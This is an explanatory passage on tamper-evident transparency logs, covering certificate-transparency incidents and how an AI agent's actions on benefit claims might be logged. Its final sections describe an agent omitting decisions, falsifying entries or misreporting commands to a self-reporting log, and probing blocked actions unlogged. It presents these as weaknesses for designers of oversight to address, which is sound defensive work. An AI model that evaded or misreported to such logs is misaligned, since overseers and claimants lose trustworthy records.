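Gossip works only if messages pass between people who were shown different versions of the log. Malvai, Falzon and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Cryptographic Authenticated Dictionaries*, warn against using the service's own channels, because a compromised server could block, delay or alter the messages. If claimants compared tree heads on a forum in the agency's portal, for instance, the agency could delete any that revealed a mismatch. Browsers have no standard way to contact each other, and home routers and firewalls obstruct direct connections. Treitz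 and Künnemann note that the web feature once used to relay tree heads through websites is now deprecated. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues found almost no gossip in use in 2020, and blamed designs that needed changes to internet infrastructure, communication among many participants, or a blockchain.

Even when gossip exposes conflicting versions of the log, it does so after a delay. The claimant may have lost her appeal by the time her tree head reaches someone with a different one.

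### Asking witnesses to countersign

Witnesses, who countersign tree heads, can stop a split view before anyone relies on it. In the protocol that Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues propose, the log operator sends each new tree head to all the witnesses. A witness checks the operator's signature and replies with the newest tree head it has stored. The operator then sends a consistency proof linking the two tree heads. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new tree head. If it is invalid, the witness can pass both tree heads and the failed proof to an auditor.

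The claimant's software then requests recent signed tree heads from the witnesses and accepts one only if enough witnesses have signed it. The witnesses don't need to communicate with each other. They learn how many entries the log has and when it grows, but not what the entries contain.

How many signatures are enough? Suppose there are $N$ witnesses and the claimant requires $k$ signatures. Let $A$ be the set of witnesses that signed one tree head and $B$ the set that signed a conflicting one. Each set has at least $k$ members, and together they can't include more than $N$ different witnesses, so

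$$|A \cap B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cup B| \;\geq\; 2k - N$$

If two conflicting tree heads each carry seven signatures from the same ten witnesses, at least $2 \times 7 - 10 = 4$ witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness signs at most one of them, because no consistency proof connects the two. The agency would therefore need four dishonest witnesses, or the keys of four honest ones. With only three, it could split the honest witnesses between the two versions, but at most one version would collect seven signatures. If the claimant required only five signatures, no witness would have to sign both versions, and the agency could get five honest witnesses to sign one and the other five to sign the other.

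Requiring more signatures makes the log easier to stall. If seven of ten witnesses must sign, the log can keep going with three missing. If all ten are honest and each is online 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least seven are available 98.7 percent of the time. But if three dishonest witnesses refuse to answer, all seven honest ones have to be online, which happens only 47.8 percent of the time. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues conclude more generally that when almost a third of the witnesses may be dishonest, the log is guaranteed to make progress only if the honest ones never go offline.

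They don't consider that realistic, so their software requests several recent tree heads from each witness, in the hope that enough witnesses have signed at least one of them. In a simulation modelled on certificate logs, with witnesses online at least 99 percent of the time, requesting the ten latest tree heads was enough to find agreement on 90 percent of logs at the first attempt. Enough witnesses accepted a new tree head in only about half a second, and a user could collect the signatures in a fifth of a second.

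The guarantee holds only if everyone uses the same list of witnesses. Otherwise, the benefits agency could give the claimant a different list filled with its accomplices. Someone also has to keep a full copy of the log and use those same witnesses, because a witness only checks hashes and would countersign a log full of invented grants.

Witnesses have gained support among the people who build logs. In slides from 2024, transparency.dev argues that gossip and checks by individual users don't protect against a compromised system, and recommends witnesses that stake their reputations on what they sign. It also publishes code libraries for running a witness. Certificate logging, however, did not depend on witnesses in 2026. The browser policies that Treitz and Künnemann examined consist of a short list of trusted logs and the number of promises a certificate needs, and they conclude that security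 still depends on trusting the log operators. In a related arrangement, WhatsApp publishes an audit record for its directory of users' encryption keys, which outside companies such as Cloudflare can verify, according to Malvai and colleagues.

### Sending promises to an auditor

Witnesses can't catch a broken promise, because a log that leaves out the refusal can still grow consistently. Someone who holds the promise has to check whether the log kept it. On the web, these promises are called signed certificate timestamps (SCTs). In SCT auditing, browsers send SCTs and their certificates to an auditor, which checks whether the logs contain the certificates. Google runs such an auditor for Chrome. If users opt in, their browsers upload a random selection of the certificates they encounter.

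The auditor learns more about the user than the recipient of a tree head does, because each certificate names a website the user visited. Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues compare the problem with warnings about dangerous websites, where a browser can store a compressed blocklist and do most of the checking itself. But nobody can list all the certificates that are missing from a log, and the logs themselves are enormous. One of Google's held more than 1.3 billion entries in early 2022.

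In the benefits case, if the agency runs the log, asking it directly reveals little about the claimant, since the agency already knows about her claim. But the agency would recognise the request and could show her a version of the log that includes the refusal. The audit office is better placed to ask, especially if it has collected promises from many claimants and checks them against the copy of the log it already downloads. The claimant could send it only her promise and the hash of her entry. These would be enough to show that the entry was missing, but the office would need the letter and the payslips to judge whether the refusal was wrong.

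Random checks can deter large-scale cheating. If the auditor checks each promise with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the log operator breaks $n$ promises, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Share of promises checked | 1 broken promise | 10 broken promises | 100 broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 89.3% | Almost 100% |

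If the audit office checked one promise in twenty, an agency that hid a single refusal would have a 95 percent chance of getting away with it, while one that hid a hundred would run a serious risk of being caught. The real odds could be worse for the claimant, because the formula assumes that the agency can't predict who will report. If people who struggle with paperwork seldom send in their promises, the agency can break its promises to them at little risk.

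### Recording tree heads somewhere else

A log operator can also record its tree heads in a log that somebody else runs, a technique Hof and Carle (2017) call cross-logging. In *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, they designed such a system for updates to Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, and tested it by replaying more than 3,000 updates from a two-year period. Cross-logging requires less cooperation between log operators than other remedies do, because the second log receives the first log's tree heads as submissions.

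Suppose the agency records its tree heads in a log run by the national archive. The claimant also asks the archive for an inclusion proof, and rejects any tree head that the archive's log doesn't contain. The agency could still submit two conflicting tree heads to the archive, and the claimant and the audit office would each find the one they expected. The archive's log would then contain evidence of the split view, but a monitor would have to find it by picking out all the agency's tree heads and checking that they are consistent. The archive could also collude with the agency and present a split view of its own log.

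Publishing tree heads on a public blockchain makes that last trick much harder. The agency could still publish two conflicting tree heads in different places on the chain, which protocols such as b_verify prevent. Either way, the claimant's software has to follow the blockchain or rely on someone who does.

### Who gets the blame

Outsiders can detect a lie without knowing who is responsible for it. Treitz and Künnemann tested which versions of certificate logging let outsiders correctly identify the culprits. Künnemann also co-wrote the 2018 work on accountable protocols that the hospital example comes from.

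The model of the whole system is written in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and tries to prove that none exist. The attacker in the model controls the network and can take over certificate authorities, logs and monitors, but can't break signatures or hashes. An honest log keeps one list of entries, while a corrupt log can keep any number of lists and show different ones to different parties, but can't forge a proof about any of them. The model assumes that Merkle trees are secure and focuses on what each party knows.

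It assumes that requests to a log travel over a secure connection, as the certificate standard requires. Otherwise, an attacker could intercept an old answer from an honest log and replay it later, so that a recent entry seemed to be missing and the log was wrongly blamed.

The property at stake is authenticity, which means that if a browser accepts a certificate, the information in it is true. Any corrupt certificate authority can violate this, so Treitz and Künnemann ask whether the system can always identify the culprits. They define tests, each of which pairs a condition on the available evidence with one or more parties to blame if the evidence meets it. If the evidence meets none of the conditions, authenticity must have held. Otherwise, the verdict has to meet the same standard as in the hospital example, with separate culprits identified separately. If one authority issues a false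 certificate and another fails to document an authority it had approved, each is responsible for its own violation.

The second property, transparency, requires that once a browser has accepted a certificate, anyone who later looks for it in the log will find it. Here too, the question is whether outsiders can identify who is responsible when the check fails.

| Design | Who must be honest so that outsiders can blame the issuer of a false certificate | Can outsiders blame a log that hides an entry? |
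|---|---|---|
| Certificates without logs | An outside validator that checks the certificates | Not applicable |
| Plain certificate logging | The logs and the monitor | No |
| Gossip of tree heads | The logs and the monitor | Yes, if the monitor is honest |
| SCT auditing | The auditor | Yes, if the auditor is honest |
| SCT auditing with signed acknowledgements | Nobody in advance | Yes, if the auditor is honest |

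Plain logging fails when a certificate authority colludes with log operators. The authority issues a false certificate, the operators sign promises to log it, and the browser accepts it. The operators then leave the entry out of the logs they show the monitor, so the monitor finds nothing wrong and nobody is blamed. Browsers require promises from two different operators, but an attacker can pick any two of the seven or eight that browsers trust. Users therefore depend on all but one of those operators refusing to take part.

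With SCT auditing, the browser sends the false certificate directly to the auditor, so log operators can't hide it. The certificate carries the issuing authority's signature, so an auditor that knows what the certificate should have said can blame that authority. The auditor can also blame a log operator that promised to include the certificate and didn't. This works only for certificates that browsers send in, and only if the auditor is honest, because a dishonest one could receive the false certificate and do nothing.

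In the attack that Tamarin found against gossip, a corrupt log proves to a browser that it contains a legitimate certificate, then shows the monitor a version without it. The monitor compares tree heads and correctly concludes the log is corrupt. But it has never seen the certificate, so it can't tell whether the certificate was legitimate or whether the authority did anything wrong.

The same thing would happen if the claimant gave the charity only her tree head. The charity could prove that the log operator kept two versions, but not that the agency had refused her unfairly. If the agency ran the log, that proof might be damaging enough. If the archive ran it, the archive would take the blame for the split view and the agency's mistake would stay hidden. To hold the agency responsible for the refusal, the charity needs the agency's signed decision and evidence of the claimant's real income.

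Treitz and Künnemann also sketch a way to hold the auditor accountable. The auditor signs an acknowledgement for every certificate it receives, and the browser does not continue without one. If a website's owner later discovers a false certificate, the acknowledgement proves that the auditor had seen it and raised no alarm. With this addition, the culprits can be identified in the model even if authorities, logs and auditor are all corrupt. Treitz and Künnemann acknowledge that nobody has worked the idea out as a practical proposal. Someone has to deliver the acknowledgement to the website's genuine owner, and certificates were supposed to solve the problem of recognising that owner. They suggest that owners pose as ordinary users to test the auditor. The benefits version is easier, since the audit office could send its acknowledgement straight to the claimant, who knows her own income.

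### An earlier and more favourable proof

Ten years earlier, Chase and Meiklejohn had reached a more encouraging conclusion. They defined a transparency overlay, a set of roles that designers can add to any system to expose bad events. A log server records the events, an auditor checks that particular events are in the log, and a monitor searches all the logged events for bad ones. The auditor and the monitor gossip with each other.

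Chase and Meiklejohn proved that an auditor and a monitor can produce evidence against a log server if it has shown them inconsistent versions of the log, or if it promised to include an event and left it out. They also proved that nobody can fabricate valid evidence against an honest log server. So for every event the auditor checks, either the monitor sees it too or the two of them can produce evidence against the log server. Chase and Meiklejohn applied the result to certificate logging and Bitcoin.

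The two results are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Chase and Meiklejohn's proof assumes an auditor that has the event itself, checks whether it is in the log, and tells the monitor about any event that fails the check. Treitz and Künnemann's model is closer to how browsers use certificate logging. In their model, nobody does this checking and reporting unless SCT auditing is switched on, which in effect restores the earlier proof's assumption, and gossip passes on tree heads without certificates.

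The proofs also differ in which parties they cover. Chase and Meiklejohn define accountability in terms of the log server's promises. Treitz and Künnemann want to name every guilty party, including the authority that issued the false certificate and a monitor that ignored it. Dowling and colleagues proved in 2016 that certificate logging protects honest logs from false accusations. They left out parties that fail to act, because they thought contracts would deal with a silent monitor better than cryptography could. Such a contract would be a weak safeguard if an agency hired its own monitor, since only the agency under scrutiny could enforce it.

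### Where the trust goes

Every remedy so far replaces trust in the log operator with trust in someone else. Malvai and colleagues review more than thirty designs for authenticated dictionaries and sort them into five models according to whom users have to trust. An authenticated dictionary lets an untrusted server prove what it has stored under a given name or number. A verifiable map of benefit decisions by case number would be one.

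In private outsourced storage, only the owner reads the data. The agency could use this to check that a cloud company had returned its files unaltered, but it wouldn't help the claimant. In public outsourced storage, other people can read the data and check that it matches what the owner signed. The claimant could then detect tampering by the cloud company, but she would still have to trust whatever the agency had signed. In the self-sovereign model, users sign their own entries. If the claimant signed her payslips before submitting them, the agency couldn't pass off altered ones as hers. She would have to look after her key, though, and the refusal would still be the agency's own statement.

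The other two models have no trusted source of data. In audited transparency, the server proves to outside auditors that it has followed the rules, and at least one auditor has to be honest. Malvai and colleagues put certificate logging in this category. In the model they call simply "transparency", users do the checking themselves. The review found no real system that works this way without also using outside auditors.

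Both of these models also assume a public bulletin board, a mechanism that shows everyone the same summary of the data. Gossip, witnesses and blockchains are all ways to build one. The review's cleanest form of transparency, which has no trusted party, therefore assumes that something already makes a split view impossible. With gossip, the claimant relies on a channel that the agency can't block and on somebody at the other end. With witnesses, she relies on enough of them being honest and on whoever drew up the list of witnesses. Cross-logging depends on a second log operator and a monitor that reads its log, and a blockchain depends on the computers that maintain it.

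SCT auditing requires trust in the auditor. On the web, this concentrates a good deal of trust in Google, which runs the auditor for Chrome and operates some of the trusted logs. Treitz and Künnemann argue that Chrome's market share also lets Google effectively decide which logs other browsers accept.

It is also unclear who will do this work and who will pay for it, which Malvai and colleagues list as an open problem. Ideally, several auditors would repeat the same checks, but in nearly all cases they would find nothing, and an auditor that checked everything is hard to tell apart from one that did no work. An audit office has a budget and a legal duty to look, but a charity or a university would need some other reason to keep countersigning the agency's tree heads every hour for years.

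## What public certificate logs have caught and missed

Website certificates provide the best evidence of whether outsiders do this kind of checking and whether it achieves anything. Public logs have recorded certificates since 2013. Software decides whether to issue most certificates, much as the benefits agent would decide claims.

A certificate authority vouches for which public key belongs to which website. When somebody requests a certificate for example.com, the authority sends them a long random number to publish on the site. The authority's software checks that the number is there, which counts as evidence that the requester controls the site, and signs the certificate. Red Sift's *High-Assurance Certificate Transparency Monitoring* (2026) counts 94 certificate authorities, in 42 countries, that at least one of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla trusts. Each of them can technically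 issue a certificate for any website, so one careless or compromised authority can put every website at risk.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over the systems of DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of certificates for websites belonging to Google, Microsoft, Mozilla, Twitter and others. According to Red Sift, attackers used the certificates against about 300,000 people to decrypt their connections and collect passwords. Most of the victims were in Iran.

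The fraud came to light because an Iranian Gmail user asked about a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites could use. Most other websites had no such protection. DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion weeks earlier but hadn't told the public. It couldn't be certain what it had signed, because its records were on the servers the intruder had broken into, and investigators found signs of tampering. Most browsers soon rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt that September. A benefits agency that keeps its only case files on its own server is similarly vulnerable.

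Google engineers began work on Certificate Transparency that year, and the first log opened in March 2013. Hicks explains that the system is designed on the assumption that authorities will sometimes issue false certificates, and is meant to prevent them from doing so in secret.

### Why authorities log their certificates

Certificate authorities gain little by publishing their own mistakes, so browsers had to require them to log certificates publicly. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft, called a precertificate, to several logs. Each log returns a promise to include it, and the authority embeds these promises in the final certificate. If a browser finds too few promises, it shows an error page instead of the website.

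Google introduced the rule in stages, since rejecting every unlogged certificate at once would have broken much of the web. In 2015 it began with extended validation certificates, a premium type for which the authority also checks the identity of the company behind the site. Chrome started to enforce the rule on 24 July 2018 for all publicly trusted certificates issued after April 2018, according to *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, a US government notice. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Sleevi, Muminović and colleagues, 2019) found wide adoption with little breakage. Firefox did not require logging until February 2025.

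Chrome now requires two promises for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for a longer one. The promises must come from different logs with at least two operators between them, and at least one of the logs must still be in good standing when the browser checks. Chrome stops enforcing these rules if it hasn't received an updated list of logs for 70 days, because by then it might reject certificates that rely on newer logs.

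Authorities hear about mistakes quickly, but not all of them act quickly. On 2 December 2025, one authority began using a log that older copies of Chrome did not recognise. A customer reported the error message 20 minutes later, and the authority stopped using the log within another 49 minutes, according to its account on Mozilla's public incident tracker, Bugzilla. That month, *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (Ayer, 2025) listed 16 authorities whose certificates some or all major browsers refused. A week after Ayer first published the problem, only five had fixed it. Some of the fault lay with the lists of approved logs. Google had set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one for adding two of its own logs to Chrome, and two of DigiCert's logs were missing from Apple's list.

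At that time an authority broke no rule by issuing an unlogged certificate. Browsers rejected it, but the authority didn't have to explain publicly why it had issued it. Since 15 June 2026, Chrome (2026) has required authorities to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate itself. If an authority fails to do so, it must report the failure publicly, and Chrome may stop trusting it. Two weeks before the deadline, DigiCert stopped letting customers opt out of logging.

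Authorities submitted about 460,000 certificates an hour to the logs in 2024, according to *Gyokuro* (2026), and Ayer's company needs a 51-terabyte database to hold a copy of every log.

Enforcement is patchy outside browsers. Ristic (2026) points out in *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap* that Apple's networking software and, more recently, Android's check for a log's promise to record a certificate, but almost all other software ignores these promises. An attacker can therefore intercept messages between mail servers using a certificate that no log contains. Logging also achieves little if nobody reads the entries. In 2023 someone, allegedly German law enforcement, obtained a certificate for the chat service jabber.ru and used it to intercept traffic. The certificate was in the logs, but nobody was checking them for it.

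### Symantec's test certificates

In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it hadn't ordered. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it under its Thawte brand. It was an extended validation certificate, the only type Chrome expected authorities to log at the time.

Symantec said that employees had created the certificate during internal testing. It dismissed some of those employees and reported 23 test certificates in all. Google searched the logs and within minutes found others missing from the report. Symantec looked again and raised its count to 187 certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge, plus more than 2,400 for unregistered domains. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016, almost two years before the rule applied to other certificate authorities.

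In January 2017, Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring service Cert Spotter, found more unauthorised Symantec certificates in the logs. Google questioned Symantec about the outside firms that issued certificates on its behalf, and concluded that poor supervision had put at least 30,000 certificates in doubt. Symantec disputed that figure. Chrome withdrew trust in Symantec's certificates in stages, finishing in October 2018, and other browsers took similar steps. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

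Without the logs, Google would have had to take Symantec's figure of 23 on trust. But the logs didn't show how Symantec supervised its partners. Google learned that from audit reports and from Symantec itself, which had to answer Google's questions because Google could remove it from Chrome. Google was also unusually well placed to punish the issuer by itself, because it owned the domain on the false certificate, ran some of the logs and made the browser.

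### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites for millions of devices. An attacker who could pose as that service could see which sites people visit and send them to false ones. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina revoked nine of them itself, some within minutes. The other three were still valid in September 2025, when outsiders noticed.

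Someone raised the matter on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through its programme for reporting security flaws, and its staff misjudged both. Cloudflare began to act on 3 September, after *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described three of the certificates on a public mailing list. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning. Others on the list then searched for more of Fina's mistakes. By the end of that day they had found an apparently unauthorised certificate for an address assigned to Oracle, and several for names that can't exist on the public internet, including some with spaces in them.

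Cloudflare should have been among the first to know. It runs certificate logs, and it also runs a monitoring service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates for their domains. It gave three reasons for missing these ones:

- Its alerts did not work for certificates issued to numerical addresses.
- It had not filtered its own alerts well enough, and it had too many names and certificates for staff to review by hand.
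- Because of all that noise, it had not switched alerts on for all its domains.

Chrome, Firefox and Safari users were safe under default settings, because Google, Mozilla and Apple did not trust Fina. Microsoft did, which exposed software that relies on its list of trusted authorities, including the Edge browser. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. Fina said it had made them for internal tests and had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare had no way to check this, and the logs do not record who has held a certificate's private key.

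Cloudflare also called the detection lucky. Most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 doesn't check for inclusion promises, so the certificates would have worked on devices that trusted Fina even if Fina had never logged them. Fina said that the certificates ended up in the logs because of an error in entering the addresses, which suggests that it hadn't meant to publish them.

### What monitoring services leave out

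Few website owners can read the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019) that even the smallest set of logs worth watching grew by 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day in 2018. Most owners rely instead on a service that copies the logs and lets them search by domain name.

Li and colleagues tested five of these services in October 2018. They searched each one for the 1,000 most popular websites, merged the results into a reference set, and counted the certificates each service had left out. The missing share ranged from 12.6 percent at Censys to 52.3 percent at Google's service. In a smaller test, they obtained 102 certificates for their own domains. Four services returned all 102 within eight hours, while Facebook's still lacked 21 of them weeks later.

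When Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked a mailing list about the research, Ayer rejected the finding that Cert Spotter had missed 47.1 percent, replying that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results. Ayer also said they had counted precertificates as missing when the service had deliberately shown the matching final certificates instead, and that they could not produce a single certificate that browsers would accept and that Cert Spotter lacked. Ayer sells the service and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is specific and consistent with the smaller test, where Cert Spotter returned everything. It doesn't explain the gaps at the other four.

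A later study followed six services for 52 days in early 2020. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, searched repeatedly for about 4,000 domains and collected 964,050 different certificates. Each service failed at some point to return between 8.4 and 65.7 percent of them. Many of those failures were delays or temporary errors, so the number that a service never returned is more telling:

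| Service | Missing at some point | Never returned during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0 |
| Google | 9.9% | 19,939 |
| Censys | 21.4% | 3,007 |
| Cert Spotter | 32.2% | 0 |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 517,837 |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 384,560 |

Most causes were ordinary bugs and limits. Facebook's service lost certificates between pages of results. Entrust's service showed at most 5,000 results. It also treated upper-case and lower-case letters as different, so an attacker with a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" could have hidden it from an owner who searched in lower case. These figures are nearly seven years old, and Facebook has changed how it returns results. Both studies also built their reference sets from the services' own results, so they could not count a certificate that every service missed.

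A domain owner can reduce the risk by using several services, or by paying for one whose contract guarantees complete results, but neither lets the owner verify that nothing is missing. Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, proposed a way to verify this. For each batch of new certificates, the log builds an extra Merkle tree sorted by domain name and signs its root along with the usual tree head. To prove that a batch contains nothing for example.com, a service shows two neighbouring entries, one sorted before example.com and one after it. The owner downloads only about 24 kilobits of proofs per log each day, though somebody still has to check that the log sorted the batch correctly. The proposal depended on a new version of the logging standard, which the industry never adopted.

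### When a log breaks down

Logs also fail, often for mundane reasons. In July 2025, DigiCert's Yeti 2025 log suffered errors that could not be repaired. *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced that Chrome would retire the log, with 24 July as the cut-off for new promises. Older promises from a retired log still count towards the two or three that a certificate needs, as long as another comes from a log in good standing. Websites with such certificates could therefore keep using them. Each certificate needs promises from at least two operators, so another log should also hold a copy of the entry.

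Retiring a healthy log can go wrong too. In January 2026 the operator of Tuscolo2025h2 took it offline and left a copy of its contents for anyone to download. The same day Ayer pointed out, in the discussion *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, that Chrome still listed the log as usable. Chrome would have kept accepting promises signed with the log's key, even though nobody could check whether those promises had been kept.

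Google does much of the monitoring of certificate logs. Under Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, it tests whether each log stays available, only adds entries and shows everyone the same contents. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a rota of security engineers who aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. The policy also lets Google remove any log at any time, for any reason. A log of benefit decisions would need a monitor with comparable staff and powers. The agency would also need to send each decision to at least two logs run by separate operators, so that one breakdown couldn't destroy the only outside copy.

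### How benefit decisions differ from certificates

Every certificate has the same fields, so software can search billions of them for one domain name. The format also lets people who know nothing about a website spot some errors, as they did when Fina issued certificates for names containing spaces. The agency could use a fixed format with fields for the case number, income, limit, decision and version of the agent. A charity's software could then flag any refusal with a logged income below the limit. It would not flag the claimant's case if the agent had logged her income as 1,940 from the start, because that figure justifies a refusal. Some decisions also depend on judgement, such as whether two people live together as a couple, and would be hard to reduce to fields.

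Someone who knows the facts has to catch those errors. Google knew which certificates it had ordered, and the claimant knows that she earns 1,490. Checking is easier for her than it was for Cloudflare, because she has only one case to check and receives the refusal letter directly. She would need a monitoring service only for decisions she isn't told about, such as a grant in her name that someone had diverted to another bank account. But some wrong decisions have no victim with a reason to complain. A claimant whom the agent overpays may not notice, or may prefer to keep quiet, so an auditor would have to look for overpayments by comparing the log with wage records.

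The benefits case is weakest at rejecting unlogged decisions. When the agent grants a claim, the bank can reject the decision if it isn't logged, as a browser rejects an unlogged certificate. But the bank has nothing to reject when the agent refuses a claim or stops a payment. A tribunal that treated unlogged refusals as void would help only the people who appealed.

Enforcement would also hurt different people. When Chrome rejects a certificate, the website can get a new one from a competing authority. If the bank rejected an unlogged grant, the claimant would go without money until the agency corrected its mistake, because she couldn't apply to another. The bank would be under pressure to let the payment through. Google could drop Symantec because websites had other authorities to use, but a benefits agency has to keep operating whatever people find in its log. Any penalty would have to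 come from a court, a minister or parliament.

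## How an autonomous system's actions get into the log

Certificates get logged because browsers reject those that aren't. Most of an AI agent's actions face no such check. A person or program has to notice the action, describe it and submit the description to the log, which protects only the descriptions it receives.

### Missing, false and incomplete records

A record can go wrong before it reaches the log. In the housing case, the agent could omit a decision by granting the claim at 9 p.m., refusing it at 10 p.m. and sending the log only the refusal. The entry for the refusal would be false if it gave the income on the payslips as 1,940 instead of 1,490, whether through a misreading, a bug or a lie.

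An entry can also be true but of little use. It could record that the agent compared 1,940 with the limit of 1,800 and refused the claim, but leave out that another program had read the 1,940 off the payslips and that someone had edited the agent's instructions that afternoon. The claimant needs those facts to find the mistake.

A log operator can reduce incomplete entries by rejecting any with blank fields. Detecting false or missing entries usually requires evidence from outside the log.

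### What a complete entry contains

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a record with eight fields for every action an agent takes through a tool, meaning an outside program such as a database or payment system. For the refused claim, the fields might contain the following:

| Field | In the refused housing claim |
|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed: refuse the claim because income is over the limit |
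| Policy evaluation | The automatic checks on that proposal, their results and the version of the rules |
| Human approval | None, or the caseworker's identity and what the caseworker saw before approving |
| Execution | The exact command that went to the case system |
| Effects | The case system's reply |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the payslips and of the other program's output, which gave 1,940 |
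| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software, its tools and its add-ons |
| Delegation provenance | Any other agent that passed the case on, and the authority it passed on with it |

Separate fields for intent and execution would show when the model proposed a grant but the surrounding software carried out a refusal. The agency would probably have to add a hash of the agent's written instructions and the version of the underlying model, since a hash of the agent's software may cover neither. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between models and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns. The supplier's contract may also forbid customers to log it.

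They also tested whether the fields help an investigator. They planted a failure in a simulated log, then searched for the automatic check that had evaluated a harmful action. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search on the structured fields returned only the correct one. The researchers invented both the failure and the searches, so the result illustrates the benefit but doesn't show how large it would be in a real investigation.

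Other formats require less. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies mandatory fields for the agent's identity, action type, outcome and trust level. A hash chain links the records, but signatures are optional, and an unsigned entry is weak evidence of who wrote it.

### From signed statement to receipt

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a general design for submitting records to a log, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes the design, which was written for claims about software, such as test results and lists of components. It became a proposed standard in June 2026. A SCITT log can record an entry without reading its content, so the same procedure would work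 for benefit decisions.

Suppose the national archive runs the log. The agency writes and signs a statement about the refusal. The signed part has to identify the issuer, here the agency, and the subject, which could be a code for the case. The archive checks the signature and then applies its registration policy, the conditions an entry has to meet. If the statement passes, the archive adds it to the log and returns a receipt, which the agency can attach to the refusal letter.

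The registration policy can require a complete record. The archive could turn away any refusal that lacks hashes of the payslips, the agent's version number or a reference to the rule that set the limit. SCITT requires the archive to log the policy itself, apply the latest logged version and keep enough information for auditors to repeat each check. The archive therefore can't relax the rules without leaving a record of the change.

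But a policy can't establish that a field's contents are true. The archive can see a hash labelled "payslips" without knowing which file produced it. The claimant can check the hash against the files she uploaded, but only if the agency hashed those same files. If she sent paper and the agency scanned it, she has no file to compare.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Registration proves only that the issuer made a statement, which may be false, by accident or on purpose. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. Entries may not follow the order in which the issuer signed them, so a grant and a refusal could appear in the wrong order. If the agency later corrects an entry, it registers a new statement about the same case, and both remain in the log.

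### Records made by the agent

Letting the agent report its own actions takes the least work. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a system for people who run AI agents on their own computers. A small trusted program called the kernel checks each action against the agent's permissions and a budget, then adds it to a Merkle tree that the agent cannot edit.

However, the kernel doesn't carry out the actions. The agent runs each command separately, then reports hashes of the input and output and a code for success or failure. The kernel checks that the report has the right format, but not that it is true. An agent can therefore create a false entry by misreporting a command, or leave no entry by not reporting it. Zhang acknowledges that the kernel records what agents claim to have done, but argues that it is still valuable to know who claimed what, when and under whose authority.

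PunkGo can also pause an action until a person approves it. The log then holds both the request and the person's response, which would help establish whether a caseworker had authorised a refusal.

On a desktop computer, PunkGo took a median of 0.7 milliseconds to record a read-only action and just under 1.3 milliseconds for other types. It handled about 400 actions a second, which is plenty for one person's agents. The log's growth is a bigger problem than speed, because the software loads every hash in the tree whenever it makes a proof. This took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries, and Zhang found it impractical to test 100,000. An agency that made 10,000 decisions a day would reach 100,000 entries in ten days, although better software could fix the problem.

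Zhang says PunkGo guarantees completeness in the narrow sense that every submitted action within the agent's permissions and budget gets a log entry. In one test, an agent submitted 20 actions, 5 of which exceeded its permissions. PunkGo logged the other 15 and blocked those 5 without logging them. An investigator might well want to know about blocked actions, for instance if the benefits agent had repeatedly tried to open the files of people who hadn't applied for anything. Zhang argues that the budget discourages such probing because each attempt uses some of it. But PunkGo checks permissions before deducting from the budget, so a blocked attempt appears to use none.

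PunkGo's guarantees assume an adversary without full control of the machine. Someone with full control could stop the kernel, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree, and could escape detection because PunkGo does not yet publish its roots. Zhang tested a direct edit to one stored entry, which PunkGo detected because the original root was still there for comparison. The weakness may be acceptable on a personal computer, where the person with full control is the one the log is meant to serve. In the benefits case, the agency has full control, and the claimant needs protection from it.

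### Records made by the software around the agent

An agent built on a language model usually acts by sending requests to software tools. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record each request as it passes. Because the gateway makes the record, the agent can't misdescribe the request, though it can still misread a payslip and act on the mistake. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for its Agent Governance Toolkit, similarly places a Merkle-chained audit log in the software that governs agents.

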